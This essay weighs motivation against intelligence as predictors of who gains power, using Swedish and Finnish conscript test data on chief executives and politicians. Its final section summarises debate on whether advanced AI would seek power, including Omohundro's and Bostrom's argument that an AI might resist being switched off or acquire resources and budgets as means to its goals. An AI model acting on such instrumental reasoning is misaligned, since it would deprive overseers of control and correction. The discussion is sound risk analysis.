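Cox's ratings are too rough to support such a fine comparison. When few records of a person's childhood survived, the raters had little evidence for a high IQ. They gave Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son apprenticed to a bookbinder, about 105. Determination is easier to find in a biography because the person's later success is already known. Cox's list also leaves out persistent people who didn't achieve enough to appear in a biographical dictionary. Many people on the list, such as composers and philosophers, were eminent but didn't have much power.

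Later researchers could use real test scores. In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for measurement error, or 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction. Judge, Bono and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.33, between leader emergence and each of two traits, extraversion and conscientiousness. But the figures for intelligence also cover how well leaders perform, and different people took the intelligence and personality tests. People's impressions of a leader's intelligence correlated more strongly with leadership than test scores did, which fits Anderson and Kilduff's finding that groups mistook assertive students for clever ones.

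### Testing nearly every man at 18

The Nordic armies have much better data for comparing the two. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, they began testing conscripts' cognitive ability in the 1940s and 1950s, and aimed to measure it independently of education. Because most young men were conscripted, researchers can link the scores of most men in a generation to later records of jobs, incomes and elections. The men took the tests at about 18, before their careers began, and the data include those who never became prominent. The data don't include women, because these armies conscripted only men.

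*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) describes the two-day examination that Swedish conscripts went through. A four-part test measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each man and gave him a single score from 1 to 9 for how well he would cope with military service. The score combined willingness to take responsibility, independence, an outgoing character, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. Being very keen to join the army didn't raise the score and could lower it.

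Researchers call this rating noncognitive ability. It partly reflects motivation, but a driven, volatile man and a calm, mature one with little ambition could both get a 6. The psychologist also saw each man's test results and information about his family, so the rating may partly reflect intelligence and social background.

The Finnish army gave conscripts a questionnaire with 218 statements to mark as true of themselves or not. Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, explain what its scores measure. Leadership motivation is how much a man likes to take charge of groups and influence people. Achievement striving is how much he wants to reach important goals, including whether he would make personal sacrifices for them. Activity-energy is how much he prefers fast, vigorous work. Dutifulness is how closely he follows social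 norms, such as returning extra change to a shop. Other scores cover self-confidence, planning ahead, sociability and how traditionally masculine his interests are.

This makes the Finnish data far more useful for studying motivation, although no score measures persistence over many years. The questionnaire also relies on 18-year-olds to describe themselves, whereas trained interviewers assessed the Swedish men.

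Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reports a correlation of 0.41 between men's overall cognitive and noncognitive test scores in Finland. If a study measured only one of them, its estimate of that one's effect would therefore include some of the other's.

### Swedish chief executives

Adams and colleagues followed 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The table gives their average scores at age 18 on the 1-to-9 scale. Small companies had assets below 100 million kronor (about $13 million), and large ones had more than 10 billion kronor.

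| | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive rating |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Engineers | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Physicians | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives of small companies | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives of large companies | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Chief executives of large companies were about as intelligent as engineers and slightly less intelligent than physicians, but they scored well above both on the noncognitive rating. The median chief executive had scored higher than 83% of the population on cognitive ability and 92% on the noncognitive rating, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than a fifth of the chief executives were in the top 5% on cognitive ability.

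Adams and colleagues also estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait raised a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. The noncognitive rating accounted for 58% of the sum of the three effects, cognitive ability for 31% and height for 12%. Most of what determines whether a man becomes a chief executive lies outside these three traits. The results also mainly describe small companies, which made up 84% of the firms.

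Among chief executives, the two kinds of ability differ less in how strongly they predict company size and pay. Chief executives of the largest companies score on average 1.1 points higher on cognitive ability and 1.2 points higher on noncognitive ability than those of the smallest. One standard deviation more cognitive ability went with about 13% higher pay, and one standard deviation more on the noncognitive rating with about 11%. Adams and colleagues report that the traits explain 9% of the variation in pay, but their model also included the calendar year and the year of enlistment, which explain 2.4% by themselves, so the traits added about 7%.

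Adams and colleagues also compared the incomes of brothers. In the population as a whole, after they allowed for education and for being a chief executive, a noncognitive rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% more income, and the same difference in cognitive ability with about 6% more. Between brothers, the figures were about 8% and 7%. Family background therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the link between the noncognitive rating and income. The study didn't test how far family background explains who became a chief executive.

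High scores were far from enough to get a top job. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive of a large company, but only 148 men in the data ran a large company. A man whose combination was at least as good as that median had roughly a one in 800 chance of running one, about eleven times the chance for the whole population.

Adams and colleagues doubt that a lack of interest explains why so many talented men never reached the top, since about 18,000 of them had gone into corporate management. But this doesn't show how much wanting the top job matters, because there were so few such jobs that more than 99% of the 18,000 would have missed out even if they had all badly wanted one. Nobody asked these men at 18 whether they wanted to run a company. Physical stamina doesn't seem to be the missing factor, because fitness and muscle strength at 18 had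 little to do with chief executives' pay once the other traits were accounted for.

The traits aren't strictly necessary either. About one in 20 chief executives of large companies had scored in the bottom 46% of the population on cognitive ability, and about the same share had scored in the bottom 44% on the noncognitive rating. Low scores on both were rarer, and only about one in 20 ranked outside the top third of the population on the traits combined.

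Men who ran family firms they had founded scored lower than the heads of companies without a controlling family, at 5.8 against 6.3 on cognitive ability and 6.0 against 6.4 on the noncognitive rating. Some of the difference is because founders' firms are smaller. Founders also don't have to impress a board to get the job, so a trait that mainly helps people in interviews would help them less.

Finnish data suggest that the wish to take charge and a liking for fast-paced work are the parts of the noncognitive rating that distinguish managers from other successful people. In Jokela and colleagues' averages by occupation, professionals such as doctors, lawyers and economists scored slightly higher than managers on all three cognitive tests. Managers scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on leadership motivation, activity-energy and sociability, but only slightly higher on achievement striving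 and no higher on dutifulness. These gaps are small, though, and the managers include many people well below the top.

### From candidate to councillor

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the Swedish test scores to records of municipal and national politicians. Politicians scored higher than the public on both cognitive ability and leadership, and men who won seats scored higher than men who were only nominated. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for family background.

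This shows that politicians stand out in both respects, but it isn't good evidence on which matters more. The leadership score covers the same mixture of energy, maturity and stability as the rating of chief executives. According to Jokela and colleagues, the army gave the leadership score only to men who had done well enough on the cognitive test to be considered for leadership training, which narrows the range of intelligence among the men who have both scores. Swedish parties also largely decide which of their candidates get seats, through the order of names on the ballot.

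In Finland, parties choose the candidates but voters pick individuals, and the ballot usually lists names alphabetically. Jokela and colleagues studied six rounds of municipal elections between 1996 and 2017, with about 25,000 records of unsuccessful male candidates and 8,700 of elected ones. Selection on intelligence was nearly the same as in Sweden. In standard deviations above the population average, councillors scored about a third on verbal and arithmetic reasoning, 0.34 on activity-energy, 0.36 on achievement striving, 0.41 on dutifulness and 0.44 on leadership motivation.

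To separate these overlapping traits, they put all the scores into one model. The table shows the percentage-point change in a man's chance of standing, and in a candidate's chance of winning, for each extra standard deviation on one score when the others stay the same. The columns with controls also adjust for occupation, education, income, municipality and year, and, for winning, party.

| | Standing | Standing, with controls | Winning | Winning, with controls |
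|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership motivation | 0.48 | 0.65 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| Dutifulness | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Activity-energy | 0.03 | −0.12 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Achievement striving | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.13 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Visuospatial reasoning | −0.09 | −0.05 | −2.4 | −2.2 |

Leadership motivation was by far the best predictor of standing for election, followed by dutifulness. Only about 1.8% of eligible adults stand in these elections, so an extra 0.48 to 0.65 percentage points raises the chance by roughly a quarter to a third. This strongly supports the idea that the wish to lead works mainly by getting people to put themselves forward, especially as the men answered the questionnaire years before they stood.

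Jokela and colleagues single out activity-energy and dutifulness as the most important traits for winning, but arithmetic reasoning predicts winning about as well. It is nearly as strong a predictor as activity-energy in the simplest model, and stronger than both traits in the model with the most controls. Activity-energy is clearly ahead (3.5 points to 2.5) only when the model adjusts for occupation, education and income but not for municipality, year and party. Adjusting for education may hide some of the effect of intelligence, because more intelligent teenagers tend to get more education.

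Leadership motivation didn't help candidates win. It had a negative effect, but this disappears when the model compares men in the same municipality and party, so it may have come from where ambitious men stood for office. If they tended to stand in bigger towns, for example, they would have faced more rivals for each seat. Another possible explanation is that men with little wish to lead stood only when neighbours urged them to, and those neighbours would probably have voted for them.

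A man must both stand for election and win to become a councillor, and about 27% of the male candidates in the data won, so the effects at the two stages can be combined. One extra standard deviation of leadership motivation raises a man's overall chance of a seat by about 17% in the simplest model and 38% in the fullest. The same increase in dutifulness or arithmetic reasoning raises it by between 22% and 26%, whichever model is used. For activity-energy, the effect is 18% in the simplest model and almost zero in the fullest. These estimates are rough, and they don't clearly show that either motivation or intelligence matters more.

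Councillors scored well above the public on achievement striving, but it surprisingly added nothing useful to the prediction once the model included the other scores. Wanting to achieve a lot may lead men into politics only if they also want to lead. As McClelland would have expected, someone who wants success but not authority has many other careers to choose from.

The results also depend on the type of cognitive test. Scores on the visuospatial reasoning test, which resembles the puzzles in a standard IQ test, had a negative effect in the model and barely distinguished councillors from the public. Terviö points out that the verbal and arithmetic tests also measure skills taught at school. A boy who worked hard at school would do better on them than an equally clever one who didn't, so some of the apparent effect of intelligence could be due to motivation.

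Economists have argued over the same problem in other data. Zisman and Ganzach claimed in 2022 that researchers had greatly exaggerated the importance of personality relative to intelligence. Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries (2022) replied in *Comment on "The claim that personality is more important than intelligence"*, defending their earlier work. They had argued that achievement tests partly measure personality, so treating such a test as a pure measure of intelligence overstates the importance of intelligence.

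### Members of parliament

Finnish members of parliament stand out much more for motivation than local councillors do. Jokela and colleagues published averages for men who ran in the 2007, 2011 and 2015 parliamentary elections. The table shows the gaps between groups in standard deviations.

| | Losing local candidates above the population | Councillors above losing local candidates | MPs above losing parliamentary candidates |
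|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership motivation | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Dutifulness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Activity-energy | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Achievement striving | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Visuospatial reasoning | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.10 |

Winners of parliamentary elections differed from losers about twice as much on the motivational scores as on verbal and arithmetic reasoning. MPs scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the population average on leadership motivation and about 0.7 above it on verbal and arithmetic reasoning. Their leadership motivation was also higher than the average for any occupational group, including managers.

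Running for parliament is far more demanding than running for a municipal council. Finnish councillors keep their ordinary jobs, and the median candidate in the 2017 local elections spent less than €200 and about five hours a week on campaigning. A man who only mildly wants the job can manage that. If national campaigns and the years before them take more work, they should favour people who want office more strongly.

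But these are simple averages for fewer than 1,000 parliamentary candidates, most of whom lost, and the researchers had to remove some people whom others might have recognised. They also couldn't link this sample to data on education or income, so the averages don't show how much of the gap comes from motivation and how much from traits or advantages that go with it.

The high dutifulness of Finnish politicians seems to conflict with van de Wardt and colleagues' finding that people who had run for office were less honest and humble than others. But the two studies measured somewhat different things. Low honesty-humility also covers greed and immodesty, and a politician could be immodest yet careful to follow the rules. The Finnish study also identified candidates more reliably, because it used election records, while van de Wardt and colleagues relied on people's own claims. The Finnish questionnaire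 included a scale for detecting people who try to look good, and future councillors scored less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher on it than other men.

Voters may favour dutiful candidates in local elections because they know the candidates personally. About half of Finnish voters surveyed after the 2017 elections were personally acquainted with the candidate they had chosen, and fewer than 10% had learned about the candidate from the campaign. Voters who know a candidate could easily know whether he or she turns up to meetings. Acquaintance can't be the whole explanation, since few voters know their MP and the gap in dutifulness was larger in parliamentary elections.

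### Does intelligence stop mattering at the top?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) reported in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that, among about 59,000 Swedish men, the very highest earners were no more intelligent than those earning half as much. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Something other than intelligence would have to explain the success of the very highest earners.

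An ordinary correlation would not produce this levelling-off. If ability and earnings both followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.4, men at the 90th percentile of earnings would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean on ability, and the top 1% about 1.1. In the Swedish data, average ability does not rise between these two groups.

According to Fortune (2023), the researchers found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages deserve them more than people who earn half as much. They suggested that family background and luck may decide who gets the best-paid jobs. Linköping University (2023) reported that differences in prestige between occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to cognitive ability. But the University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledged in a press release that the study measured only cognitive skills. It therefore could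 not show whether top earners were more determined, more sociable or better at managing people.

Terviö soon repeated the analysis with Finnish data on 336,000 men and found no levelling-off. Both studies averaged earnings over about 11 years around the age of 40, and their graphs look very similar for the bottom 90% of earners. Above that point, ability rises even faster with earnings in Finland. Men in the top 1% of earnings were on average at the 80th percentile of the cognitive test, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. About 29% of them scored in the army's highest category. In Sweden, the share of men in the highest category fell steeply among the top 3% of earners.

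To protect privacy, the Finnish records list each wage in the top 1% as the median for that group. This hides the differences among the highest earners, which should make a rise in ability near the top harder to detect, so the result is more convincing.

Terviö considered several possible reasons for the difference between the countries. The studies covered people born in somewhat different years, and the Swedish cognitive test had four parts instead of three, but neither seems likely to matter only for the top tenth of earners. Tax rules might also lead rich people in the two countries to report their income differently, as wages or as returns on capital, but leaving out business income made little difference in Finland.

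Differences in test-taking are a more promising explanation. Swedish men took the test before military service, and the data cover about 94% of them. Finnish men took it in their first weeks of service, and the data cover about 80%. If some future high earners in Sweden didn't try, because they had other plans or hoped to avoid service, their scores would understate their ability. Terviö offered this only as speculation, and could think of no economic reason why intelligence would stop mattering at the top in one country but not the other.

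A later study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, *Steeper at the Top*, added Norway. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The results were very similar in the two countries, with the link between ability and earnings steepest at the top. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

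Sweden now looks like the exception, but nobody seems to have explained why. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) published the code for the Finnish and Norwegian analysis (*tervio/steeper-at-the-top*), so a researcher with access to the Swedish registers could repeat it on them.

Adams and colleagues' study gives some reason to think that intelligence matters at the top even in Sweden. It used the same army's tests, and among chief executives, cognitive ability kept rising almost linearly with pay. The two Swedish results could both be true if the highest earners include many people in occupations that pay very well but select less strongly on intelligence. In Adams and colleagues' data, finance professionals earned about 28% more than physicians but averaged 6.3 on cognitive ability, compared with 7.5 for physicians. Still, Finland and Norway have bankers and doctors too, so this would explain the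 disagreement only if the mix of occupations differed between the countries.

Even if the Swedish levelling-off is real, it doesn't show that motivation takes over from intelligence among top earners. In Finland, where Terviö could measure both, the noncognitive score rose with earnings in almost the same way as the cognitive one, and just as steeply at the top. The noncognitive score combines all the personality scales, weighted to best predict earnings, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the wish to lead or to achieve.

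Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, studied half a million Finnish men and found that the labour market rewarded noncognitive skills more, and cognitive skills less, in 2015 than in 2001. But the reward for extraversion grew most among low earners and people on the edge of employment, so this is weak evidence about business leaders. Conscientiousness, like cognitive ability, led to higher education and well-paid jobs, while extraversion led to less education and more work experience. Jokela and colleagues looked for a similar shift among Finnish politicians and found no systematic trend.

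## What share of power these findings credit to motivation

Swedish chief executives stood out more for their noncognitive rating than for their intelligence, and Finnish members of parliament stood out more for leadership motivation than for reasoning. It is tempting to conclude that human power comes more from motivation than from intelligence. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. People who want power more, or pursue it for longer, tend to end up with more of it.
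2. Motivation predicts who gains power better than intelligence does.
3. The connection exists because motivation brings power, and not because success brings motivation.
4. Whatever best explains why some people have more power than others is also what human power mainly depends on.

The studies of AT&T managers and Finnish candidates support the idea that wanting power helps people get it, but this desire can come with traits that hurt their chances. In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova (2023) found that cynical people had a stronger desire for power, mainly to keep others from exploiting them. Yet among about 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years, the more cynical ones were less likely to reach a leadership position. Colleagues may distrust cynical people, so this doesn't show that the desire itself is useless.

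### Dividing up the variance

Comparing motivation with intelligence as predictors of power requires three correlations. As an illustration, suppose motivation correlates with power at 0.30, intelligence with power at 0.27, and motivation with intelligence at 0.41. The 0.30 is a round number close to the estimates for the personality traits that best predict who becomes a leader. The 0.27 is Judge, Colbert and Ilies's corrected estimate for intelligence and leadership, and the 0.41 is Terviö's figure for Finnish cognitive and noncognitive scores.

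Squaring the first two correlations gives 9% for motivation and 7.3% for intelligence. Adding these would count the overlap twice, so the total has to allow for it:

(0.30² + 0.27² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.27 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.41²) = 0.116

Motivation and intelligence together explain about 12% of the variance in power. Intelligence by itself could explain 7.3%, which leaves about 4% that only motivation explains. Motivation by itself could explain 9%, which leaves about 3% that only intelligence explains. Either trait could account for the remaining 5%.

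Motivation accounts for 78% of what it and intelligence explain together if we credit it with the part they share, and 37% if we credit that part to intelligence. The correlations can't show how to divide the overlap, because it has several possible sources. Clever teenagers may become ambitious because they keep succeeding, hard-working ones may learn more and so do better on intelligence tests, and some families encourage both traits.

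The ranking also changes easily with the inputs:

| Assumption | Explained together | Motivation alone | Intelligence alone | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 12% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Motivation correlates with power at 0.20 | 8% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Motivation and intelligence are unrelated | 16% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Motivation's correlations corrected for a reliability of 0.6 | 16% | 8% | 1% | 7% |

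The last row matters because questionnaires about motivation are probably less reliable than intelligence tests. If so, the starting figures understate motivation's share. But the correction assumes that the questionnaire measures only motivation, and the Nordic noncognitive scores also include emotional stability and social skill.

The other 88% of the variance comes from family, timing, institutions, luck, other traits and measurement error. Some of it could be motivation that the questionnaire didn't measure. In an early version of Adams and colleagues' study of Swedish chief executives, the heads of large companies were in the top 5% of the population on their combined traits but in the top 0.2% on pay. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the gap between chief executives' pay and everyone else's.

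None of these percentages describes an individual. *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior* makes this point about a twin study that estimated the heritability of one leadership style at 59%. The figure doesn't mean that genes produced 59% of any one leader's score. Similarly, nobody can say that 4% of a prime minister's power comes from motivation.

The balance also depends on the outcome. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) pooled 74 studies with 80,145 people. Intelligence and motivation together explained 24% of the variance in achievement. Intelligence alone accounted for 16 of those 24 percentage points and motivation alone for about 4, the same as motivation's share in the example about power.

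Ability and motivation are closer in importance at work. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, found that the two contributed equally to job performance. Ability accounted for 78% of the explained variance when researchers measured performance objectively, but only half when they relied on judgements such as supervisors' ratings. Promotion usually depends on a superior's opinion, so the equal split is probably the better guide to careers in firms. Lasting motivation, the kind that matters for a long career, predicted performance less well (0.23) than motivation for a particular task did (0.37).

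### Do the two add or multiply?

All of this assumes that the effects of motivation and intelligence add together. If they multiply instead, asking which contributes more to a person's power makes as little sense as asking whether length or width contributes more to a field's area.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that ability made almost as much difference to performance among people with low motivation as among people with high motivation. They studied 40 samples with 8,507 people, mostly using raw data or new analyses from the original researchers. One standard deviation more ability went with performance 0.22 standard deviations better among people with low motivation, and 0.25 better among people with high motivation. The gap should have been larger if performance were ability multiplied by motivation, as many psychologists had assumed, so that a brilliant person who made no effort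 would achieve nothing.

The separate effects of ability and motivation made up about 91% of the explained variance, and the interaction between them about 9%. The interaction's share was larger in studies of actual jobs, at 17%. It was also larger in published studies (12%) than in unpublished ones (2%), perhaps because results that fitted the theory were easier to publish.

Vancouver and colleagues objected in 2021 with a thought experiment. A very strong man who would rather play video games lifts no weight, and neither does a keen weightlifter who is paralysed. In their reply, *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues accepted that multiplication would describe these cases. But they pointed out that such people are missing from real organisations, because firms don't hire people who can't do the job at all, and employees with no motivation quit or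 get fired. They also applied their critics' preferred test to 69 datasets and found no significant interaction in 90% of them.

The two sides are mostly describing different people. The effects of ability and motivation can be additive across the range found in ordinary workplaces and still be multiplicative when either is close to zero.

Gaining power may also differ from performing well, because people often have to pass through several stages to get power, and their chances at each stage multiply. Suppose 2% of people stand for office and 25% of candidates win, so that 0.5% of people gain a seat. If strong motivation raises the chance of standing to 2.6%, and high intelligence raises a candidate's chance of winning to 30%, someone with both has a 0.78% chance of a seat. Adding the separate gains from motivation and intelligence to the original 0.5% would give 0.75%. Whether the effects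 add or multiply therefore barely matters for ordinary differences between people, but it matters a great deal for someone who would never stand, because their chance is zero however intelligent they are.

### Small advantages over a long career

Small advantages compound over yearly promotions just as they do over the stages of a career. In a hypothetical firm, an ordinary employee has a 10% chance of promotion each year and a more driven one has 12%. After 20 years, the ordinary employees would average 2.0 promotions and the driven ones 2.4, a difference few colleagues would notice. But 8.3% of the driven employees would have had at least five promotions, compared with 4.3% of the ordinary ones. For at least seven promotions, the figures would be 0.67% and 0.24%.

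The calculation would be the same if the extra two percentage points came from intelligence, so compounding alone is no reason to credit motivation. But persistence also adds years of competition. An ordinary employee who stops competing after 10 years has a 0.16% chance of five promotions, while an equally ordinary colleague who keeps going for 20 years has about 26 times that chance. This is the best arithmetical argument for sustained motivation, and it holds even if the persistent person is no better at the job.

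In this example, each promotion is independent of the last, but in real careers one promotion often helps a person get the next, since it brings contacts, a better title and a chance to be noticed. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, and it means that the effects of luck can also compound.

Van de Rijt and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning early success on four websites, as Healy (2014) describes in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*. On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, they chose 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to a random half. Other people then gave money to 70% of the projects with a donation and 39% of the rest. Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* (2014) reports increases of 9 to 31 percent across the four sites. The 31 is evidently the percentage-point gap on Kickstarter, a relative increase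 of about 80%.

Bigger gifts did not increase success proportionally. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects with no planted donor attracted further money, compared with 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. The effect was weaker on Change.org, a petition site. When van de Rijt et al. (2016) repeated that experiment with up to 60 added signatures, the effect was significant but very small. The researchers doubted that cumulative advantage alone could produce extreme inequality.

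Research grants are closer to power than online donations are, because they give people control over money and staff. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, scientists who scored just above the cut-off in one competition later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that winners of an early grant later brought in more research income. Overall, their academic output was no different, although women who won became more influential in their fields. So an early win can increase someone's resources without improving most winners' work.

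Part of the funding gap arose because some scientists who narrowly lost stopped applying. They had started out with nearly the same scores as the narrow winners, and losing was part of why they stopped. Anyone who compared the scientists 20 years later without knowing this would find that the successful ones had persisted and the others had given up, and might well conclude that persistence explained the success.

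Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, showed that this problem is very general. They used an urn that starts with one black ball and one red one. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The chance that the first three draws are all black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four.

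The urn could be replaced with people who each have a fixed talent for drawing black, spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The chance that a randomly chosen person draws three black balls in a row is also one in four, and the two models agree on every other sequence as well. If black balls were promotions, no statistical test on the career records could distinguish a firm of equally talented people who differed only in luck from a firm of people with very different talents. Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that for any model based on lasting differences between people, there is another that produces the same records through reinforcement alone.

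This undermines biographies that infer a leader's drive from a long run of victories. It weakens the Nordic studies much less, because the armies measured the men's traits before the men had won any victories.

### What power does to the people who hold it

A large body of research supports Magee and Galinsky's argument that holding power changes people. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with 269,534 people, found that power was associated with more attention to rewards, better moods and less inhibited behaviour. Power was less strongly associated with reduced caution, such as paying less attention to threats.

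Evidence on lasting personality change is less consistent. *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared employees who became supervisors with similar employees who did not. It used an American study that ran for about 20 years and included 90 new supervisors, and an Australian one that ran for eight years and included 431. Conscientiousness rose more among the new supervisors in both countries, by 0.37 standard deviations in the American study and 0.12 in the Australian one. Heavier job demands accounted for the difference in the Australian study, the only one in which the researchers could check this.

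*Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader* (Asselmann, Holst and Specht, 2023) found the opposite in a German survey with 2,683 leaders, about five times as many as in Li and colleagues' two studies combined. After becoming leaders, people grew less conscientious, less extraverted and less willing to take risks, though their self-esteem rose.

One possible reason for the conflict is that Li and colleagues included only people who were still supervisors at the last survey, four or ten years after they were first recorded in the role. New supervisors who became careless may have lost the job and so been left out of the comparison. Such disagreements are also common in the field. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* concludes that most effects of life events on personality don't match earlier research and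 vary with how personality is measured.

In the German study, future leaders were already more extraverted, conscientious, emotionally stable and willing to take risks years before they led anyone, so power can't have created the whole difference. But they also became more extraverted and more willing to take risks as promotion approached. A personality test shortly before a promotion may therefore measure people who are already adapting to the role they expect.

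Tests at 18 avoid most of this, but they measure only the traits a person had before the career began. The case of the scientists who gave up after a narrow loss suggests that each success strengthens the wish for the next one. If so, much of the motivation that keeps someone in politics for 30 years may result from success during those years.

### Qualities that everyone shares

A quality that everyone has to the same degree explains none of the differences in power between them, however necessary it is. So even if better data solved all these problems and showed that motivation caused twice as much of the variation in power as intelligence did, it wouldn't follow that human power depends mainly on motivation.

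Epidemiologists know this problem well. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) pointed out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones won't detect that cause. They will find only what makes some people more susceptible than others.

The area of fields is a simpler example. If every field in a county is 100 metres wide but their lengths vary, length explains all of the variation in area and width explains none. Someone who had studied only those fields might conclude that width was unimportant, even though a field with no width has no area.

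Nearly everyone in the studies of power could speak, read, plan a year ahead and guess what other people were thinking. Nobody could run a company or win an election without most of these abilities. The correlation of 0.27 for intelligence measures only the effect of having somewhat more or less of them than other people. The few men who largely lacked these abilities would mostly be missing from the Finnish data, since the army exempted some men on medical grounds.

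By the same reasoning, explaining only 4% of the variance by itself doesn't make motivation unimportant. Almost everyone wants some influence over other people and will make some effort to get it. A person who wanted nothing would presumably gain no power, but studies of managers don't include such people.

The shares of variance that motivation and intelligence explain also depend on how a society hands out power. If a country chose its parliament by lot from all adults, neither would explain any of the variation in who sat there. If it used a competitive examination, intelligence would explain much more than it does now, even though the people were the same. Researchers studying a single country could not detect the effect of the selection rule, because everyone there lives under it.

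The studies can support the claim that, among adults with ordinary human abilities in countries such as Sweden and Finland, motivation predicts who gains power about as well as intelligence does, and sometimes better. Their samples vary too little to show what power requires in general. Chimpanzees, for example, compete hard for rank but lack the abilities needed to run a company.

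## What the human findings imply for AI systems

Some researchers expect advanced AI to be more capable than any politician but, unlike chimpanzees, to have no desire for rank. If they are right, AI systems could become far more intelligent than people without ever trying to take control from them.

### Ability without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun are the best-known defenders of this view. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) starts from the idea that reasoning is a form of computation, which a machine can use to pursue any goal. In later writing, extracted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls it a fallacy that intelligence implies a will to power. He argues that the two occur together in humans only because natural selection, a competitive process, produced us. He is also credited with the phrase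 "alpha-male psychology", used in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* for what people wrongly project onto intelligent machines.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct to give it an urge to dominate. LeCun also told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, according to CoinGeek. LeCun expects AI systems to take their goals from humans, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*.

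LeCun's example combines the claims that intelligent people don't especially want power and that they don't especially get it. The evidence for the first is fairly good. Dominant students in Anderson and Kilduff's groups were no better at maths than the others, and Finnish doctors and lawyers scored slightly higher than managers on reasoning tests but lower on leadership motivation.

The claim that very intelligent people don't get power is weaker. Heads of large Swedish companies were about as intelligent as engineers, and well above the average man. The very smartest people are rarely in charge, but that would be true even if intelligence and power correlated at 0.3. Einstein is also an odd example of someone who couldn't get power, because Israel offered him its presidency, a largely ceremonial post, in 1952 and he turned it down.

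### Power as a means to something else

The standard reply is that an AI system could seek power even though intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine built only to win at chess would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computing power, even if its designers gave it no drive for power, because both would help it win more games.

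The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He agreed with Pinker that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but argued that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith limited the argument to systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would let them do.

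How long a goal takes matters too. Suppose an operator tells one system to translate a letter by noon and another to raise a charity's income over ten years. Controlling the charity's budget and not being replaced in year three would both help the second system reach its goal, but neither would help the first translate the letter.

Most research on the need for power measures how much people enjoy having an impact, so it doesn't bear on whether an AI system might seek power as a means to another goal. Two other findings are more relevant because they involve people who wanted power for the sake of something else. Gulzar and Khan got more men in Pakistan to stand for office by presenting it as a way to help others, and Stavrova found that cynical people want power mainly so that nobody can exploit them.

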